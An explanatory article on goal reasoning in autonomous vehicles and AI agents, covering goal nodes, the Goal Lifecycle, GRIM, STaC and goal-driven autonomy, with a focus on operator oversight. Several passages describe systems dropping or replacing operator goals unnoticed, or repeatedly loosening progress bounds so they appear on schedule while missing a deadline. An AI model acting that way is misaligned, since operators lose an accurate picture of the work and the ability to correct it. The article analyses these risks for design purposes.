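# Autonomous systems that change their own goals under a human operator: design, oversight and failure

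## What it means for a machine to change its own goals

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. A human operator usually sets its goals, but some systems can also drop, postpone or replace a goal without being told to when circumstances change. Researchers call this ability goal reasoning. Anyone who builds or supervises such a system has to decide how far it may change the operator's goals, and under what conditions.

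A simulation described in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) illustrates the main distinctions. Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory simulated two unmanned vehicles that had to survey an airport and two office buildings, find an important person and set up communications after a natural disaster. If one vehicle found debris blocking the access road to the airport, it could drive around the debris and rejoin its route. It could also plan a new route from the far side of the runway, with a new search pattern. In both cases it would still survey the airport. But if it gave up on the airport and drove to the nearer office building instead, the operator would get a different mission from the one she ordered, possibly for a good reason and possibly without knowing it.

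### Repair, replanning and goal change

Planning research has a compact way to state the difference. Describe the world at any moment as a set of facts, and call that set a state. A goal *g* is then a smaller set of facts that ought to be true, such as "airport surveyed". Roberts, Vattam and colleagues (2014), in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, write the states that satisfy it as

S_g = {s ∈ S | g ⊆ s},

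that is, every possible state *s* that contains all the facts in *g*. A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the world from its present state into S_g. The detour changes a few actions in the sequence and the far-side approach changes nearly all of them, but S_g stays put in both cases. Driving to the office building instead replaces S_g. Michael Cox, whose formal model Aha summarises, writes the step as a function β(s, g) → g′, which takes the current state and the current goal and returns a goal that may or may not be the old one.

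Researchers use the word "replanning" inconsistently. Roberts and colleagues treat repairing a plan, planning again from scratch and forming a new goal as separate responses to a problem, and they class an obstacle on the route as a case for planning from scratch. They also list two milder responses, loosening the expectations against which the system judges its progress and deferring the goal. At one point they call repair "the so-called replanning approach", but Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, use "replanning" to mean planning from scratch, as opposed to repair, which is clearer. They compared the two methods and found that repair produced new plans faster and with fewer revisions, a result that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) still cites. Fewer revisions also help the supervisor, because an operator who has already checked the old route has less to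 recheck.

Fox and colleagues also observe that a plan can fail because the world differs from what the planner expected or because the goals have changed. A goal change usually leads to a new plan, but a system may also replan while keeping the same goals, so someone who sees the vehicle turn round on a map display cannot tell whether its goals have changed.

It also makes sense for a system to look for a new plan before it looks for a new goal. Aha's group built this order into part of its Tactical Battle Manager, a program that flies simulated drones as wingmen to a human pilot. For some kinds of surprise, the program first looks for a new plan that serves the current goal, and it forms a new goal only if it finds no such plan.

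### Operators, goals and constraints

The operator is the person who gives the system its goals and may change or withdraw them while it runs. A goal is a state of the world that the system is trying to reach or maintain, as distinct from the plan for reaching it. A goal update is a message the operator sends during the mission that adds, withdraws, reprioritises or constrains a goal, such as "leave the airport, a helicopter has it covered". If the vehicle abandons the airport because of its own sensor readings, without such a message, it makes a self-directed goal change. The vehicle's movements may be identical in both cases, but in the second the operator may still believe that someone is searching the airport.

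Constraints limit how, when or with what resources the system may pursue a goal. Roberts and colleagues illustrate them with a robot that travels between two points through wind or current. A corridor around the expected track is a soft constraint, which the robot should respect if it can. A larger box around the corridor is a hard constraint, which must hold at all times. They also divide constraints by origin, into those that came with the goal (from a human operator, for instance) and those the system added while working out the details.

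The division between goal and plan matters more than they suggest. They count allowing more time as a repair of the plan, which is right if the system chose the time limit itself. But suppose the operator wanted the airport surveyed by noon because a relief flight lands at one. A vehicle that extends the limit to three o'clock has changed the goal as far as the operator is concerned, even though *g* is still "airport surveyed".

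Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguishes transient goals, which a system reaches and then sets aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect continuously, such as never colliding with anything. He notes that invariant goals do not ensure progress, since a vehicle can avoid collisions by staying parked at base. His invariant goals are hard constraints in the terms above, and "goal" is a slightly unfortunate name for them, because permission to revise goals should not extend to them. Not every goal of maintenance is a hard constraint, however. A vehicle might reasonably stop maintaining a radio relay over the airport to answer a more urgent need.

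### When goal change is worth having

According to Aha, the usefulness of goal reasoning depends on two properties of the setting, one of which is whether the operator is always reachable. If so, the operator can control the machine continuously, and the machine doesn't need to direct itself. Underwater vehicles are the clearest example of the opposite case, because they may be out of contact for weeks and their sonar gives them limited information about their surroundings.

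The other property is whether anybody can list the right goal for every situation in advance. Aha writes such a list as a function F_g: S → G, which maps each situation the system can encounter to the goal it should then pursue. If the list is complete, the system can look up its goal, so goal reasoning is useful only where writing the whole list isn't feasible.

His group's sea tests support the first condition better than the second. In Chesapeake Bay, the researchers gave an underwater vehicle an area to survey and simulated an unknown surface vessel nearby. When the simulated vessel emitted active sonar pings, the vehicle broke off the survey and retreated to a safe point, then resumed work once the pinging stopped. This was a self-directed goal change, and a useful one for a vehicle that cannot contact its operators. But the researchers had foreseen hostile sonar and written the rule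 for retreating by hand, so the vehicle's choice was close to looking up a prepared response. Aha lists reducing the dependence on such built-in knowledge as future work.

Many systems are better without the ability to change their own goals. If the airport survey runs over a reliable radio link with an operator at the screen, a vehicle that meets debris can stop and ask. If the mission has a single obvious fallback, the operator can write it into the orders. Aha adds that the ability is of no use to a system that never meets a situation that warrants new priorities. He also calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

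Reachability is a matter of degree, however. Aha lists pilot distraction among the difficulties for drone wingmen, and a distracted pilot can be hard to reach even with a working radio. A user who sets a software agent to work and goes to lunch is unavailable in much the same way. Aha also allows that goal reasoning can be useful when the operator is present, though the case for it is stronger when the operator is out of reach.

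### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long tried to grade how much a machine does by itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and examined what the operator does at different degrees of automation. Its scale has ten levels, from full human control to a computer acting on its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, begins its history of such scales with this one. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the ten levels into a model that covers types of automation as well as levels, and the SAE J3016 standard applied graded levels to driving.

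For AI agents, the TrustX scheme adopts a newer proposal from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role it leaves to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, so a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy.

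| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct all the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or reject certain actions, resolve blockers |
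| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

The names of the levels on Feng and colleagues' scale can be confusing. An "operator" at level 1 directs the work step by step, whereas the operator of the survey vehicles sets goals and may then not intervene for hours. "Consultant" is more confusing, because it refers to the human at level 3, whom the agent asks for help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which uses "consultant" for an AI at level 2 that the human asks for help.

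The survey team's place on the ladder can also change. Feng and colleagues' level 5 observer cannot change the course of the agent's activity, so a person who can send goal updates is not at level 5. If the radio link fails halfway to the airport, the same person has less control than a level 5 observer, because they can no longer use even the off-switch.

Ranking systems on a single scale of autonomy can also mislead, because it doesn't separate freedom to change plans from freedom to change goals. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with one request: the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent takes over more of the planning at each level, and at level 5 it changes its plan when it runs into obstacles, but the goal remains the one the user set. The Tactical Battle Manager is closer to the reverse. It may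 replace its active goal when it predicts failure or detects a better target, but it assembles its plans from templates that air-combat experts supplied, within the speed and angle limits of a mission briefing.

Other measures diverge in the same way. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. By their definitions, a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Sifakis instead measures autonomy by how rich a set of goals the system can pursue. An agent that needs approval for certain actions but may redefine its task between approvals could well be riskier than an unsupervised agent with a fixed task in a closed simulator. A risk assessment is more informative if it records separately who may choose the plan, who may change the goal and who may lift a constraint.

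### Explicit goals and goals in a language model

Goal changes are easier or harder to notice depending on where the system keeps its goals. In the Naval Research Laboratory designs, a goal is a data record. Roberts and colleagues call theirs a goal node, and it holds the goal's constraints, the possible ways of achieving it, the way currently selected and a marker for the goal's current stage. A programmer can print that record at any moment. When the system changes its own goal, it edits the record, so the software can log the time, the old goal, the new one and the rule that triggered the change. Sifakis proposes a similar design for autonomous systems in general, with goals stored in a knowledge base that the perceiving and deciding parts of the system share.

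A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools over many steps. By default, it has no such record. It receives the operator's goal as text, and how it responds depends on the model's training, which also instils tendencies that no one wrote down as goals. Sifakis describes AI systems that learn from data as opaque because their behaviour comes from the interaction of millions of parameters. The operator's instruction can therefore remain unchanged in the model's input while the agent works towards something else, and an observer has to infer the change from what the agent writes and does.

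When a goal is stated in ordinary language, the distinction between changing a plan and changing a goal is also less sharp than it is under S_g. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level 4 agent ignores articles it cannot open. If those articles were most of the serious research, and the finished report relies on press coverage, it is hard to say whether the agent changed its plan or its goal, because "Help me understand" does not define which set of states would meet the goal.

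An explicit goal record can also be precise about the wrong thing. The disaster simulation measured a survey's remaining uncertainty by how much of the search pattern the vehicle had yet to travel. Aha concedes that measuring the area the sensors had actually covered would be more accurate. A vehicle with a fogged camera could complete the pattern and mark the airport as surveyed. A language model may at least use a reason that nobody turned into a data field, such as "we need the runway for relief flights". Developers can also combine the approaches by keeping an explicit goal list outside the model and letting ordinary software control who edits it. People can then inspect the list, but not how the model interprets it.

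Explicit goals have the longer research history. Aha traces it back to 1983, when Laird and Newell gave Soar, a general problem-solving architecture, a procedure that creates a subgoal whenever the program reaches an impasse. He also lists Norman and Long's 1996 work among the early studies of agents that select their own goals. In 2007 Cox described an agent that combined planning, execution and goal generation, and his design directly inspired the Naval Research Laboratory group. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha followed in 2010 with goal-driven autonomy, a model in which a mismatch between expectation and observation can lead to a new goal. Researchers held a workshop on the subject that year and four more between 2013 and 2017. In 2014 Roberts and colleagues introduced the Goal Lifecycle, a model of the stages a goal passes through. The laboratory built it into the Situated Decision Process,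 its design for controlling a robot team under operator guidance. A variant of that design ran the simulated survey of the airport and the two office buildings.

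## How an operator's goal becomes a vehicle's action

Suppose the operator of the survey team sends the order "survey the airport by noon and keep off the runway". Neither vehicle can act on that sentence. Software has to turn it into a record, work out ways of doing the survey, choose one, divide the work and translate each vehicle's share into movements. In doing so, it adds details the operator never mentioned, such as which end of the airport to start from. If something later goes wrong, the software may revise those details freely but not the order itself, so the record has to show which is which.

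### The goal node

Roberts and colleagues write the record for a goal *g*, the goal node, as

N_g = ⟨C_g, X_g, x, o⟩.

C_g is the set of constraints on the goal, X_g is the set of possible ways to achieve it, *x* is the way the system has currently chosen, and *o* is the stage the goal has reached. For the airport order, C_g would hold the noon deadline and the ban on the runway. X_g would be empty until a planner produced some search plans, and *x* would stay blank until the system picked one. Each member of X_g is called an "expansion" rather than a "plan" because it might also be a single rule, a switch of behaviour or a special algorithm for a robot team. Aha's later version of the node also stores the plan's expectations, which are what the system should observe if the plan is working, and any discrepancies between them and what it does observe.

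In this notation, the split between constraints that came with the goal and constraints the system added is

C_g = C_given ∪ C_added.

The operator gave the noon deadline and the runway limit. If the planner decides that one vehicle should finish the northern half by ten, the planner has added that limit itself and can move it to half past ten without consulting anyone.

Roberts and colleagues call a constraint "given" if it comes from the process that invoked the goal reasoning, which may be a human operator, a coaching program or another reasoning process. In a system with several layers, a limit that one layer adds therefore reaches the layer below as a given. The lower layer cannot determine that "by ten" came from a planner and "by noon" from the operator. If it treats both as fixed, the system loses useful slack, and if it treats both as adjustable, it may relax the operator's deadline.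 A designer can avoid this by labelling each constraint with its original source and passing the label down with it.

### The Goal Lifecycle

The Goal Lifecycle extends an older account of planning, in which a planner starts from every possible plan and adds constraints until it has narrowed them to one. Roberts and colleagues apply the same narrowing to goals. As a goal moves forward, fewer courses of action remain open and the system is more committed to those that do. Aha describes five steps that take a goal from order to execution:

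1. *Formulate* creates the goal node and sets its initial constraints, prerequisites and criteria.
2. *Select* picks the goal for active pursuit, after checking that its prerequisites hold and that the system has the resources.
3. *Expand* generates possible plans, with a set of expectations for each.
4. *Commit* picks one of those plans.
5. *Dispatch* starts carrying out the plan and sets the criteria for judging the goal during execution.

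Any of these steps can be simple or elaborate. *Select* might be a rule that takes up every goal as soon as it exists, or a learned policy that compares the goal's priority with that of whatever is already running. In classical planning, an outside process formulates and selects the goal, and the planning program only finds a plan for it.

Once the vehicles are moving, the system monitors them, either passively or by checking at intervals. When an event affects the goal, an *evaluate* step determines whether it helps or harms. Evaluation doesn't have to interrupt execution, so a vehicle may still be driving towards the debris while the software evaluates it. If the event makes no difference, the plan continues. If the goal is complete or has failed, the system drops it.

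Otherwise the system has to resolve the problem, usually by sending the goal back to an earlier stage. The lifecycle has a named step for each response: *repair* adjusts the plan, *re-expand* has the planner generate a new set of plans, *defer* keeps the goal for later, and *formulate* replaces it with a new one.

The system can also adjust its model of the world, but it must still decide what to do about the goal. In Roberts and colleagues' example of the robot in a current, the goal-reasoning software could widen the track it accepts and ignore later deviations within it, without passing the change to the steering software. The two parts of the robot would then use different tracks, which is harmless in open water but riskier near a runway.

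Continuing, repairing and re-expanding all leave the vehicles surveying the airport, as long as the system keeps the given constraints. If the system defers, drops or replaces the goal, the operator doesn't get the survey, at least for now. All of these are ordinary transitions in the lifecycle, which has no separate step for asking the operator. A designer who wants one has to build it into the rules for each transition.

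### From the operator to the vehicle

The Situated Decision Process (SDP) runs this lifecycle in its top software layer, the Mission Manager. According to Aha's description of the design, the airport order would reach a vehicle as follows.

The operator sends the goal update and its constraints to the Mission Manager. A subject-matter expert has already supplied it with a goal network for this kind of mission. The Mission Manager selects the airport goal, generates plans, commits to one and draws up a schedule. The Coordination Manager interprets the schedule and passes on the commands that apply, such as "survey the northern half". The Team Executive assigns each command to a vehicle. On the vehicle, the command is an input to a finite state automaton, a fixed set of behaviours with rules for switching between them. Another component generates the automaton from a logical specification,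 with a formal guarantee that the automaton matches the specification.

Information also travels up from the vehicles. In the 2014 outline of the project, Roberts and colleagues list the events that should reach the goal-reasoning layer: a vehicle achieves a substantial part of its task, it determines that it cannot achieve its current part, or its state changes in a way that its automaton has no response to. The upper layer also chooses the goals first for a computational reason: generating an automaton becomes harder as the number of goals grows, so choosing them in advance leaves each vehicle a smaller problem.

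Vehicles at the bottom of this chain have some freedom. Before pursuing a goal, a vehicle checks conditions such as whether it has enough fuel to get there. If a check fails, a contingency behaviour takes over and may land the vehicle or return it to base to refuel. A vehicle can therefore leave the airport while its goal node is still marked "dispatched". This isn't strictly a goal change, since the Mission Manager's goal is still to finish the survey. But an operator who looks only at the list of goals would think the survey was under way, and the Mission Manager can't evaluate the delay until the vehicle reports it.

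Where the goal reasoning runs also determines what happens when a radio link fails. The SDP controls the team centrally and is meant for a forward operating base. The Mission Manager can still adjust the team's goals if the operator steps away, but a vehicle that loses contact with the base has only its automaton's prepared responses. The design therefore suits a busy operator better than a vehicle that spends weeks out of contact. For the Chesapeake Bay trials, Aha's group ran the goal-reasoning program on board the underwater vehicle, on a single-core processor.

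### The airport survey in GRIM

Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), a 2016 variant of the SDP, ran the simulated survey. It treated each of the three areas as a separate survey goal and judged every goal by one measure, the uncertainty remaining in the survey, which it also showed to the operator.

Aha defines this measure as a length, the distance of the search pattern still to be travelled, but plots it in square metres, on a scale that runs to 40,000. The program probably tracked the length, because Aha treats measuring the covered area as a future improvement. The axis may be mislabelled, or someone may have multiplied the length by the width of the strip that the sensors sweep. If that width was constant, the multiplication would stretch the curves without changing any of GRIM's decisions.

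GRIM first formulated each survey goal by setting limits on how much uncertainty could remain as time passed, including a deadline. It then selected the airport and generated four plans, which used either one or two vehicles at either normal or fast speed. Each plan included a curve showing how quickly the uncertainty should fall. After GRIM committed to a plan, the dispatch step added a second curve for the worst acceptable performance.

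As an invented example of how the curves work together, suppose the search pattern is 12 kilometres long and one vehicle starts at 6 am. At its normal 3 kilometres an hour, it should finish at 10 am. On the worst-case curve it finishes at 11 am, and the operator's deadline is noon. At 8 am the vehicle should have 6 kilometres left, or 7.2 on the worst-case curve. If it has 7.5 kilometres left, it has crossed the worst-case bound, which warns the system while it can still respond. At its present pace, the vehicle would still finish at 11:20 am, before the deadline.

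Crossing the bound triggers the *evaluate* step. If the survey already meets its completion criteria, GRIM marks the goal as completed and drops it. If the vehicle has violated the goal's own constraints, GRIM marks the goal as failed and drops it. Neither has happened in the example, so GRIM goes on to resolve the problem. It may re-expand the goal and commit to a plan with both vehicles, or repair the existing plan by adjusting the parameters that determine the expectations and bounds.

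Loosening the worst-case curve only postpones the next warning, whereas raising the vehicle's speed makes an earlier finish more likely. A system that loosened the curve repeatedly could reach noon with the survey unfinished, despite appearing to pass every intermediate check. Limiting the number of times the system can loosen the curve, or never letting the curve extend past the operator's deadline, would prevent this.

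Aha's group also ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. They concluded that the resolve strategies let GRIM complete more goals under uncertain and changing conditions, but Aha gives no figures for the size of the improvement. The study compared versions of the same program in simulation. This is evidence that having some way to recover from trouble helps, but not that GRIM would do better than a competent human dispatcher or a simpler planner.

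### More than one goal

GRIM selected only one of the mission's three survey goals. Aha says that his group's lifecycle agents assume a single goal node and only one algorithm for each step of the lifecycle. He wants later versions to compare goals before choosing and to stop discarding the ones they don't choose immediately. An operator who orders three surveys would want to know whether the system keeps the office buildings as a goal while the vehicles survey the airport.

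The underwater vehicles had a similar limitation. Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, describe goal selection in their earlier models as reactive and limited to single goals. Those models also left out cost estimates when calculating how useful a goal was.

In 2014, Roberts and colleagues sketched a "goal memory" for handling several goals. It is a table with a row for each goal and columns for its priority, its stage and measures such as cost or risk. Another column holds the goal's inertia, a bias against changing its stage because of what the system has already invested in it. Without some inertia, a vehicle might keep switching between two almost equally valuable surveys.

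In 2021, Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues at the laboratory extended this work in *Goal Lifecycle Networks for Robotics*, which links many goal nodes into a network that records which goals must come before others. They demonstrated it with a two-armed robot that sorted four cans into two bins, three small quadrotors that inspected three points, and a simulated disaster response. Pandemic restrictions kept them away from the physical robots, so these demonstrations were also in simulation. The sorting robot was given the cans' positions instead of having to find them.

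In their model, a problem is solved when the network is empty. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a radio relay over the airport, never leaves the network, and they left such goals to future work. Aha also lists a communications relay among the goal types that GRIM did not yet include, even though setting up communications was part of the disaster mission.

### Goal updates at each stage

An operator may send a goal update at any point in the lifecycle, and the right response depends on which stage the goal has reached. The table below is an inference from the lifecycle's steps, not a published specification. In the row for adding a goal, the stages refer to the goal that already occupies the vehicles.

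| Update | Formulated or selected | Expanded or committed | Dispatched | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Drop the goal | Drop the goal and its plans; free any reserved vehicles | Order a safe stop, wait for confirmation, then drop | Report that the work is complete |
| Lower the priority | Select again among all goals | Select again; keep the plans for later | Continue, or defer the goal at a safe point | Report that the update came too late |
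| Tighten a constraint | Add it to the given constraints | Remove plans that break it; re-expand if none remain | Evaluate at once; repair or re-expand if necessary | Check the result; propose a new goal if it falls short |
| Add a goal | Formulate it; compare it with the existing goal | Formulate it; check for competing claims on vehicles | Formulate it; leave the current goal running until selection favours the new one | Formulate it and consider it for selection |

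A goal is harder to withdraw once it has been dispatched to a vehicle. Roberts and colleagues allow the system to drop a goal from any active stage, which means the system forgets it. That is fine for a goal that exists only as a record. But suppose the operator sends "leave the airport, a helicopter has it covered" when a vehicle is halfway through its search pattern. If the Mission Manager deletes the goal immediately and the message doesn't reach the vehicle, the vehicle will keep surveying the airport, and its later reports will have no goal node to attach to. The system should therefore send the stop command down the chain first and keep the record until the vehicle confirms that it has stopped.

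An aircraft can't be left without a goal in mid-air, so withdrawing its goal should trigger a default behaviour such as landing or returning to base.

The 2021 network model tracks execution separately from the goal's stage and records each action's outcome as success, interrupted or failed. An airport survey that the operator called off should count as interrupted. If the system records it as failed, anyone who later reviews the log, or any program that learns from it, may conclude that airports are hard to survey.

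After an operator tightens a constraint, the vehicle may be on course to violate it while still doing exactly what the system expects. In the 12-kilometre survey, the vehicle is on schedule at eight o'clock and due to finish at ten. If the operator then moves the deadline from noon to half past nine, the vehicle will miss it, but its progress will still match the system's expectations, so nothing will trigger an evaluation. The system therefore has to evaluate the goal when the update arrives.

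The system may reasonably hesitate before abandoning one survey for another on its own judgement, but this inertia should not apply to the operator's updates. If the operator withdraws a survey, the work already done is no reason for the system to resist. The system could report its progress ("the survey is 90 per cent complete") and let the operator reconsider.

Finally, withdrawing a goal may leave behind other goals that the system created to serve it. If debris blocked the airport road, the system might have created a goal of clearing or mapping another way in. Once the operator withdraws the airport survey, that goal has no purpose unless something else depends on it. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the goal memory might need to record each goal's parent. With that record, the system can find the leftover goals and either drop them or ask about them.

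### Giving a strategy instead of a goal

The SDP takes goals from the operator and works out who should pursue them. Operators could instead supply a strategy that sets who works where, in what order and within what limits, while many of the specific goals emerge during the mission. In *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination*, Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez built such a system, called STaC (subteams, tasks and constraints), and tried it in three field exercises that other people ran. The "agents" were human responders, so the software directed people rather than vehicles.

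Each exercise took place in a park that stood in for a disaster area. Teams had 90 minutes to earn points by rescuing casualties and restoring gas, power and water. Nobody knew how many casualties were at a site, or what was damaged there, until someone had surveyed it. Every team had two commanders at a base and eight people with different skills in the field. One team relied on radios and a traditional command structure. The STaC team also had tablet computers that reported positions and delivered instructions, and a third team had the same equipment with different software.

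A STaC strategy consists of threads, each with a subteam and an ordered list of places and types of goal. In one example, a single responder surveys four sites while one pair repairs gas supplies and another repairs power. The subteams then re-form, and three people start moving casualties from three sites but stop after moving six. Finally, everyone rescues the critically injured at two more sites until time runs out. A strategy can include "rescue the injured at site *a*" before anyone knows whether there are injured people there.

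During the exercise, the software calculates which skills each discovered goal requires and releases the people who aren't needed. It works out the total from the individual actions. When three gas repairs each need one specialist, the software takes the maximum, one, if the planner assigns them to the same person in turn, and the sum, three, if the planner schedules them at the same time. When a survey finds no gas damage at a site, the gas pair skips that site.

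Software can reassign a responder in seconds. Maheswaran and colleagues noticed that human commanders could take minutes to work out new assignments and sometimes forgot to pass them on. In one of their examples, a responder asks for a power specialist and then manages the repair alone. The commander has to remember to redirect the specialist, who will otherwise make a wasted trip.

The STaC team beat the radio team by a significant margin in all three exercises, while the third team did not succeed. Better equipment alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the third team had it too. But three exercises are a small sample, and human responders can use common sense when an instruction is slightly wrong, which survey vehicles can't be relied on to do.

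The researchers also checked whether planning software could manage without a human strategy. They gave several planners a much easier version of the problem, with every goal known in advance, fixed travel times and no failures. Only two could handle even five sites. This was a good reason to involve a human strategist at the time, though it is weaker evidence about current planners.

Strategic guidance gives the system less room to change goals in ways the operator didn't foresee. STaC can skip a site or move someone to the next task, but the strategy has already allowed for those changes. In the SDP, the limits on what the system may pursue come partly from the expert's goal network, prepared before the disaster, which the operator may never have read. A STaC strategy comes from the people planning that day's operation, but they have to think of more in advance. If a fuel depot catches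 fire and the strategy has no goal type for fires, the software can't assign anyone to it.

STaC's test was also more demanding than GRIM's, because it was held outdoors against trained human teams. That does not show that strategies are better than goals in general, and the two can be combined. For example, the survey team's operator could order all three surveys and add that only one vehicle may work at the airport before noon. That instruction would be another given constraint in the goal node, and the planner would have to discard both of its two-vehicle plans for the morning.

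## Noticing that a goal no longer fits and choosing another

When something happens that the operator's orders don't cover, such as a fire at the airport's fuel depot, a system has to notice that the mission has departed from the plan and find a goal that suits the new situation before it can respond sensibly. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha split this work into four steps in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010). Several research groups have since built on their model, and much of the later work concerns where the new goal should come from.

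### The four steps of goal-driven autonomy

In goal-driven autonomy, the planner supplies a plan together with an expectation for each action in it. While the system carries out the plan, it repeats four steps, which Aha describes as follows:

1. *Discrepancy detection* compares what the system observes after an action with what it expected.
2. *Explanation generation* looks for a cause of any discrepancy.
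3. *Goal formulation* produces a new goal from the discrepancy, its explanation and the current state.
4. *Goal management* updates the list of pending goals and passes one of them to the planner.

If a survey vehicle expects a clear view of the airport but its camera shows smoke, the smoke is the discrepancy and a burning depot might be the explanation. The new goal could be to map the edge of the fire. The goal manager then decides whether to do that before surveying the runway. None of the four steps involves the operator, although a designer could add a consultation before the last one.

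The model does not specify which algorithm to use for each step. To detect discrepancies, the software on Aha's underwater vehicle flagged any unexpected or missing fact, but it flagged a number only if it differed from the expected value by more than a set tolerance.

The 12-kilometre survey from the previous section shows why that tolerance matters. The vehicle starts at 6 am, should cover 3 kilometres an hour and has until noon to finish. Suppose mud halves its speed from the start, so that it falls 1.5 kilometres further behind every hour. With a tolerance of 300 metres, the software detects the delay after 12 minutes, but it may also raise an alarm every time the vehicle steers round a few potholes. With a tolerance of 3 kilometres, it detects the delay at 8 am, when the vehicle has 9 kilometres left and can still finish on time by averaging 2.25 kilometres an hour. With a tolerance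 of 6 kilometres, it detects the delay at 10 am, and the vehicle would need to travel at its normal speed until noon. With any wider tolerance, the warning comes too late for one vehicle to meet the deadline at normal speed.

A single tolerance for the whole mission is therefore crude. The underwater vehicle's planner instead gave each action its own range of acceptable values, which reduced false alarms. A survey vehicle could have a wide range for crossing rough ground and a narrow one for driving beside the runway.

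Detection also depends on the information the goal-reasoning program receives. In one test of an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software could not determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle strayed well off course, but the control software never reported this to the goal-reasoning program, which therefore could not have detected the discrepancy even with a tighter tolerance.

A system that looks only for trouble can miss a good opportunity, because the opportunity may not violate any expectation. The Tactical Battle Manager has seven detectors. Some look for particular dangers, such as an incoming missile or low fuel, and one compares the whole situation with the program's predictions. Another looks for enemy aircraft that have become easier to attack than the current target.

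The explanation step is useful because the same observation can require different goals depending on its cause. Suppose the survey vehicle's wheels are turning but its reported position stays the same. It may be stuck in mud and need another route, or its positioning receiver may have failed, in which case it is still moving and should stop before it reaches the runway. The underwater software searched for events that would explain an unexpected observation. It attributed engine noise to another vessel, which required no new goal, and active sonar pings to a hostile vessel, which did require one.

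A wrong explanation can lead a system to choose a goal suited to a situation that doesn't exist. Some designs leave out the general search for causes. A component of the Tactical Battle Manager uses each enemy aircraft's angle, speed and altitude to classify it as attacking or evading. This is quicker than searching through possible histories, but it can't explain an event outside those categories.

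In the last step, the manager must be able to rank goals and keep the ones it sets aside. The underwater vehicle gave each goal a priority and pursued the one with the highest priority. It could resume its survey after retreating because the survey was still among its goals. If the pilot orders a new goal, the Tactical Battle Manager switches to it at once, without comparing it with the old one.

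### Rules from programmers and trainers

ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), a program that Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented in 2010, formulates goals with hand-written rules. Each rule specifies a situation, the goal to adopt in it, and a fixed number for the goal's importance, called its intensity. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the three naval training scenarios used to test ARTUE. In one, ARTUE controls a ship carrying cargo when a severe storm arises and another vessel starts to sink. ARTUE then adds the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing the people on the sinking vessel.

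An operator or inspector can read such rules before the mission and afterwards find the one that was applied. But the programmers have to foresee the situation, and a small difference in a rule's wording can decide what happens. The Tactical Battle Manager has two rules for an enemy aircraft that begins to attack it. They are identical except that the system changes its goal if the aircraft is within a certain distance and ignores the attack if it is farther away.

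In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) replaced ARTUE's hand-written rules with examples from an expert. Their program, T-ARTUE (trainable ARTUE), stores past situations with the goal that the expert chose in each. When it detects a discrepancy, it finds the most similar stored situation and adopts the same goal. The less similar that situation is, the more likely the program is to ask the expert instead.

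Similarity is difficult to judge because a situation consists of 40 to 70 facts, and typically only one to five of them matter. In one example, the program correctly sends a ship to shelter, but partly because of a helicopter's position, which is irrelevant. T-ARTUE looks for facts that recur whenever the expert picks the same goal, proposes them as a general rule and asks the expert to confirm it. The expert can also review the program's decisions after a run and correct a goal or the reasons for it.

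Powell and colleagues ran 30 training trials in each of two scenarios and repeated the series ten times. They compared T-ARTUE with ARTUE, which used expert-written rules. T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of ARTUE's performance after five trials in the submarine hunt and after fifteen in the storm scenario. It asked roughly 27 questions per training series in the submarine hunt and 11 in the storm scenario.

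The "expert" in these tests was a program that answered every question immediately and correctly. When Powell and colleagues made it overlook some of T-ARTUE's mistakes, T-ARTUE learned more slowly, but its eventual performance was not much worse. When the expert never criticised, T-ARTUE sometimes failed catastrophically, because it kept an early wrong assumption that its own questions didn't expose. A survey vehicle could fail in the same way if a busy human trainer answers its questions but never reviews its runs.

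Ripple-down rules make each lesson explicit. Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, added them to the Naval Research Laboratory's goal-reasoning software. Such a rule set starts with a default and grows by exceptions. Adapted to the survey team, it might look like this:

    if true then survey
      except if injured_person_seen then wait_with_person
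        except if medic_present then survey

The trainer adds the last line after seeing a vehicle wait beside someone a medic is already treating. In Brameld and colleagues' program, the trainer pauses the simulation, goes back to the moment of the mistake if necessary, and picks a better goal. The program then shows the new situation beside an earlier one in which the old rule was right. The trainer marks the difference that matters, and this becomes the condition for the exception, so the earlier situation keeps its original answer. The trainer builds a second rule set in the same way to determine which goals come first.

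Brameld and colleagues tried the program on simulated cities after an earthquake, where it directed fire engines, ambulances and police. The trainer taught it on a small test city and then on a map of Kobe with 200 civilians and 90 responders. The same rules then worked without changes on a map of Montreal, where the program created 1,380 goals in 270 time steps. This is encouraging as a demonstration, but the rules that carried over, such as "unbury anyone who is buried", would suit almost any city. They describe their results as preliminary.

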